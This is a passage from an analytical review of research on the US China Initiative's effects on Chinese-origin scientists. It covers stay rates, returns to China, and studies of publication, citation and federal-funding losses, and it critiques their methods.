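NCSES (2025), the National Science Foundation's statistics office, tracked people who had earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019. In 2023, 83% of the Chinese graduates still lived in the United States, compared with 86% of the Indian graduates and 73% of the whole group.

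In the early 2000s, more than 90% of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after five years, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Flynn and colleagues cite a National Science Foundation rate of 83% for Chinese students who graduated in 2012, six years before the Initiative, so much of the decline seems to predate it. Those who began their careers during the Initiative apparently stayed at about the same rate as the 2012 graduates.

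The two 83% figures may not cover exactly the same interval after graduation, and neither covers established professors. Both are consistent with the 3.6-point drop in Flynn and colleagues' data, because that drop is measured relative to other graduates and could have occurred because those graduates became more likely to stay.

### AI researchers

Computer science is a good field to check for an exodus because its Chinese-born researchers were frightened and had excellent job offers in China. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, started with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and worked or studied at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, 10 worked in China and 3 were elsewhere.

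Because the sample has only 100 people, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. There is also no earlier group to compare them with, and the boom in American AI gave these researchers an unusually strong reason to stay. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a mass departure. It is also consistent with Shvadron and colleagues' finding that between 20% and 30% of graduates with AI-related doctorates leave within fifteen years.

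The ten who returned were prominent. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about researchers who never come to the US, whom a count of departures doesn't include. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled researchers who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, and more of those from China seemed to be staying there from the start.

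Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, is more pessimistic about universities. Wang used public information and surnames to identify 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities. About half had started their first American faculty job in 2018 or later, which Wang reads as a sign that universities had lost many of their older professors. But fast hiring would produce the same pattern. If the number of professors grew by 10% a year, roughly the rate Wang reports, 49% would have arrived in the past seven years even if nobody had ever left.

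### Prominent returns

Individual cases show more about motives, though often less than their publicity suggests. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a return to China in 2019 and became a dean at Peking University. Xie and colleagues use his case to illustrate an "exodus" of senior researchers. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people home. It is evidence of how people in China saw the move, but it does not establish why Zhu left.

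The quantum physicist Duan Luming resigned a chair at the University of Michigan for a post at Tsinghua University in 2018, the year the Initiative began, but he already had long-standing ties to China. According to *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, he joined a Chinese talent programme in 2001, helped set up Tsinghua's quantum centre in 2010 and held a professorship there alongside his Michigan post from 2011. He could have moved even without the prosecutions, although they did make it riskier to hold posts in both countries.

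China's Thousand Talents programme had been recruiting Chinese-origin scientists since 2008, and it added a version for younger scientists in 2011. Among ethnically Chinese scientists publishing in elite journals, the number moving to China from anywhere in the world rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of a 2026 working paper. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States. The researchers, who inferred ethnicity from names, also found that the strongest scientists had become relatively more likely to return, mainly in chemistry, so a headcount may understate the loss.

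Very prominent Chinese scientists have continued to leave American posts for China since the Initiative ended, with more than a dozen doing so in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Researchers interviewed for the article mention unstable American funding and suspicion of China, but also larger Chinese research budgets, work at the technological frontier and the difficulty Asian scientists have in reaching senior positions in the United States. ICAS's *Coming Home* lists 50 tenure-track scholars who left in the first half of 2025, a second-hand figure it credits to Princeton University and the news site VnExpress.

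These recent moves are weak evidence about the Initiative's effects, because they came years after it ended and during the upheaval in American research funding. They also don't show that prominent departures have become more common, because nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list for the years before 2018.

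## What happened to research output and funding

Three studies used difference-in-differences to measure what happened to the research of scientists who stayed in the United States, which the 2023 PNAS paper by Xie and colleagues did not measure. Jia and colleagues followed scientists of any ancestry who had worked with partners in China, as did Li, Ma and colleagues in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026). Flynn and colleagues followed researchers with Chinese names, whether or not they had ties to China.

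| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Years compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 life scientists who had published with partners in China | 78,086 who had published only with other foreign partners | 2015–18 and 2019–21 | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers | 228,139 similar researchers of other ethnicities | 2013–15 and 2016–19 | 8–11% lower output, 10% higher rate of ceasing to publish |
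| Li and colleagues | 6,926 scientists with at least three papers with partners in China | 13,685 similar scientists with only other foreign partners | 2014–18 and 2019–23 | 17.5% less federal funding |

All three found losses, but they disagree about who lost and when the losses began.

### Life scientists with partners in China

Jia and colleagues studied people who ran research projects, inferring who they were from authors' positions on papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Researchers in the China group published an average of 5.9 PubMed papers a year before 2019, so a 2% fall means only about one fewer paper every eight years.

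The loss in citations was larger. The China group's papers from an average year in 2015–2018 had gathered 384 citations per scientist, compared with 147 for an average year in 2019–2021. The comparison group's figures were 114 and 48. Both groups' figures fell because newer papers have had less time to gather citations, but the China group's fell to 38% of its earlier level and the comparison group's to 42%. The China group therefore had about 9% fewer citations than if its figure had fallen in the same proportion as the comparison group's, or 10% fewer after adjusting for ethnicity and earlier output.

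The losses appeared at most universities and were no larger at those with publicly known investigations. The China group also published fewer papers with Chinese partners and did not make up for this by working more with other countries.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists about the reasons. The NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory. Others felt they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Several had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, and many had recruited students and postdocs through their partners there. The few who felt little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

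The choice of comparison group may exaggerate the losses. Jia and colleagues excluded anyone who had published with a Chinese partner by 2018, but not those who first did so later. Comparison scientists could therefore gain from new Chinese partnerships only in the "after" period. The bias is probably small, since few scientists had reason to start working with China then.

### Whether fewer citations mean weaker work

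Jia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the work got weaker or other scientists became less willing to cite it. But papers from 2017 and 2018 receive most of their citations after the investigations began. If other scientists had started avoiding the China group's work, those papers should have done worse than the group's papers from 2015. Jia and colleagues found no decline until the papers from 2019, which suggests that the papers themselves had changed.

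That change could have happened without a loss of quality. A Chinese co-author's colleagues may cite a joint paper because they know the co-author, so papers written without that person can get fewer citations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group's papers with only American co-authors also lost citations. Two of the scientists interviewed felt they had done their best work with colleagues in China and worried that their future work would matter less.

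In Li and colleagues' data, which cover all of science and engineering, scientists with Chinese partners went on average from publishing as much as the comparison group to publishing about 8% less. Average citations per paper, adjusted for field and year, fell almost equally in both groups. Li and colleagues report a sustained decline in citation impact from a fuller analysis, but their averages suggest that these scientists mainly wrote fewer papers. In Jia and colleagues' data, by contrast, such scientists wrote nearly as many papers but attracted fewer citations.

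### Researchers with Chinese names

Flynn and colleagues studied researchers in science, engineering and medicine whose papers from 2008–2012 mostly listed US addresses. They matched the ethnically Chinese ones, again identified by name, with others who had similar publication records, collaborators and career lengths. From 2016 on, the ethnically Chinese researchers published 8% fewer papers relative to their matches, and 11% fewer in American journals. Weighting papers by journal standing gave similar results.

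They also stopped publishing at a 10% higher rate, which Flynn and colleagues estimate meant 1,858 additional people stopped. Flynn and colleagues also estimate that 92,197 papers are missing, but they count every paper as if it had a single author, so the true number is probably much lower.

The matching kept only 273,316 of 749,589 researchers. Those kept had published an average of 3.7 papers in 2008–2012, compared with 9.0 for the full set, and by 2012 they had been publishing for about four years rather than ten. Many were probably students, postdocs or occasional authors. Some may have moved to China after 2012, which the study would miss because it assigned location from earlier addresses. Because the data stop in 2019, someone who published in 2017 and next in 2020 appears to have quit.

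Flynn and colleagues found that output fell by about 8% both for researchers with ties to China and for those without. They counted a researcher as having ties if they had a Chinese co-author, a Chinese grant or a past address in China, or had cited research from China. Output fell by 5% among people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom were probably born in the United States. Fear of making a mistake on a disclosure form can't easily explain the drop among researchers without ties, because they had little to disclose.

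### Why the results differ by ethnicity

In Jia and colleagues' data, ancestry alone does not appear to have put scientists at risk. Relative to non-Asian scientists without Chinese partners, citations rose by about 10% for Asian scientists without Chinese partners, fell by about 10% for non-Asian scientists with them, and fell by only 2% for Asian scientists with them. Having Chinese partners therefore reduced citations by a similar amount for both groups, about 12 percentage points for Asian scientists and 10 for non-Asian scientists.

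Among scientists with Chinese partners, Asian scientists lost an extra 7% of citations to NIH-funded papers and an extra 20% of citations to Chinese-funded papers. They may have moved away from both funding sources, or stopped acknowledging Chinese grants.

Counting all Asian scientists together, not just Chinese ones, may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. If three in ten of the Asian scientists without Chinese partners were ethnically Chinese, and their citations had fallen by 8%, the others' citations would have had to rise by about 17% to produce the group's average.

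The different years probably matter more. If ethnically Chinese researchers' output fell in 2016 and then stayed low, most of the drop would already be present in Jia and colleagues' "before" period of 2015–2018, so their comparison would not show it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Jia and colleagues broke down citations by ethnicity, while Flynn and colleagues counted papers and weighted them by journal.

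The two studies also followed very different scientists. Jia and colleagues studied established life scientists with foreign partners. Flynn and colleagues' matched sample covered many fields, and most of the scientists in it published about one paper a year or less. An early-career engineer without a secure post could well have given up research in a climate that a senior biologist could withstand. The differences in years and in kinds of scientist could together explain most of the disagreement, but nobody has run both comparisons on the same data.

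### Federal grants and changes of topic

Li and colleagues studied scientists who had led or co-led at least one grant, dividing each grant's money equally among its leaders and across its years. After 2018, federal funding for those with Chinese partners fell by 17.5% relative to the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8%, but this result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

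The 17.5% probably overstates the money lost. Li and colleagues averaged the logarithm of each scientist's yearly funding and included years without a grant, which normally count as zero. A scientist who goes from $100,000 to nothing then lowers the sum of the logarithms by 11.5. If three-quarters of a group hold $100,000 each a year, and an extra 1.7 in every 100 scientists in the group lose all of it, the average logarithm falls by about 0.19. That converts to a loss of 17.5% (e^−0.193 − 1), but the group has lost only about 2% of its money. The number of federal grants fell by roughly 2–3%, judging by the averages in the same analysis.

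The study covers only grants received, so it can't show whether these scientists applied less often, as many in the surveys had considered doing, or whether reviewers rejected them more often.

Some scientists responded by changing what they worked on. Li and colleagues note that Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose charges were dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. To measure such moves, they compared the journals a scientist cited in new papers with those cited in an earlier five-year period. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals and 1 means no overlap. Scientists with Chinese partners started with an average score of about 0.5, and their scores rose by only 0.01 more than the comparison group's.

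Scientists who moved further lost less funding. In Li and colleagues' model, the effect on the logarithm of federal funding is −0.525 + 0.685 × the score. The estimated loss is 41% for a scientist with a score of 0, about 17% at 0.5, and zero at 0.77. These percentages have the same problem as the 17.5%. Scientists who could change topic may also have been more likely to win grants anyway, although Li and colleagues found that the moves began before the scientists received new grants.

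Changing topic did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent, whom Li and colleagues identified by their names, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out some benefit. It did not clearly protect junior scientists either. In fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, scientists who moved further from their previous topics lost more.

It is also unclear whether Asian scientists changed topic more than others. Li and colleagues write in their discussion that Asian scientists did, even those without Chinese partners. But their results show only that Asian scientists with and without Chinese partners changed topic by about the same amount, which could equally mean that neither group changed much.

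By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. Asian scientists made up 56% of those with Chinese partners but 64% of those who stopped publishing.

### Whether the losses began in 2016 or after 2018

Flynn and colleagues date the break to 2016, two years before the Initiative. They conclude that ethnically Chinese researchers were reacting to perceived hostility more than to any one policy. The losses among researchers without ties to China support this, as does a change in citation habits. After 2016, American teams with an ethnically Chinese author cut the share of their references that went to research from China by 0.65 percentage points relative to similar British teams. The average share was only 2.6%. American teams as a whole showed no significant change.

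But 2016 is early even for that explanation, because many papers published that year reported work done in 2015 or before, and Donald Trump won the presidency only in November. Prosecutions may have contributed, since Flynn and colleagues note that cases later linked to the Initiative were under way well before its launch. China's recruitment of young scientists could also have contributed.

Flynn and colleagues had only three earlier years of data, 2013 to 2015, to check that the two groups' output was moving in parallel, so they could easily have missed a slow divergence. Their comparison group also includes American-born researchers, so a change that hurt immigrant scientists in general could look like an effect specific to Chinese scientists.

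Jia and colleagues found no break in 2016. The output of scientists with and without Chinese partners followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2018 and diverged in 2019. However, this comparison could have missed a decline among Asian scientists in 2016, because they made up 28.5% of one group and 11.5% of the other. If all of them had lost 8% of their output that year, the gap between the groups would have changed by only 1.4 percentage points (17% × 8%). Both dates could be right, since ethnically Chinese researchers may have begun to fall behind their peers in about 2016 and scientists with Chinese partners in 2019.

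Flynn and colleagues' results can't be attributed to the Initiative because the decline started too early and their data include only one full year of papers after the launch. The losses found by Jia and colleagues and by Li and colleagues fit the Initiative's dates better, but they also fit the timing of the NIH investigations, new university rules and, from 2020, the pandemic.

Jia and colleagues compared fields and found that the loss of citations was 2.7 percentage points larger for every 14-point increase in the share of a field's papers with NIH funding, which suggests that the NIH investigations contributed to the loss. The loss was also 6 points larger for every 4-point increase in the share of papers written with Chinese partners, but lockdowns of Chinese laboratories could explain that pattern as easily as US prosecutions could.

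The pandemic can't explain the losses in 2019. But because papers take time to publish, the investigations can probably explain those losses only if scientists abandoned projects that were close to publication.

### The effect on research in China

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied the Chinese side of these partnerships. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors in 2008–2012 with 17,858 who had relied on European ones, and followed both groups to 2021. China's lockdowns affected both groups, so the pandemic distorts this comparison less than it does the American studies. The results still combine the effects of all the American restrictions of 2018, including the NIH investigations. They may also include earlier effects, because the study used 2015 as its baseline in case researchers had already responded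 to Trump's election.

Researchers who had relied on Americans received 6% fewer citations and published 9% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of journals. The journal result is more reliable because the two groups' citation trends already differed before 2018. Citations from other authors in China also fell, so American reluctance to cite Chinese work was not the only cause.

These researchers found enough new co-authors to replace the Americans, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The losses were concentrated among researchers whose American partners had usually been the last author, normally the head of the laboratory. Those researchers published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while researchers whose American partners had mostly played supporting roles saw no significant change.

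Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss in China, but they measured dependence on American papers rather than on American co-authors. They compared Chinese researchers who had mostly cited American work with those who had mostly cited British work. A researcher who loses an American co-author loses access to that person's skills and equipment, but one who relied on American papers can usually still read them. Flynn and colleagues' data also ended in 2019, before most of the effects that Aghion and colleagues measured could appear.

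The two studies agree on the change in the number of papers. Flynn and colleagues estimated a fall of 2.4%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Aghion and colleagues also estimated a fall of 2.4% (0.074 papers a year from an average of 3.06), but they found larger losses in citations and top-journal papers.

China's overall scientific rise continued, but Aghion and colleagues estimate that the lost collaborations reduced the country's total number of papers by about 4%. They estimate that if the collaborations had continued, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. Both estimates assume that losing American co-authors hurt other Chinese researchers as much as it hurt those in the study, who had depended on Americans far more than most.
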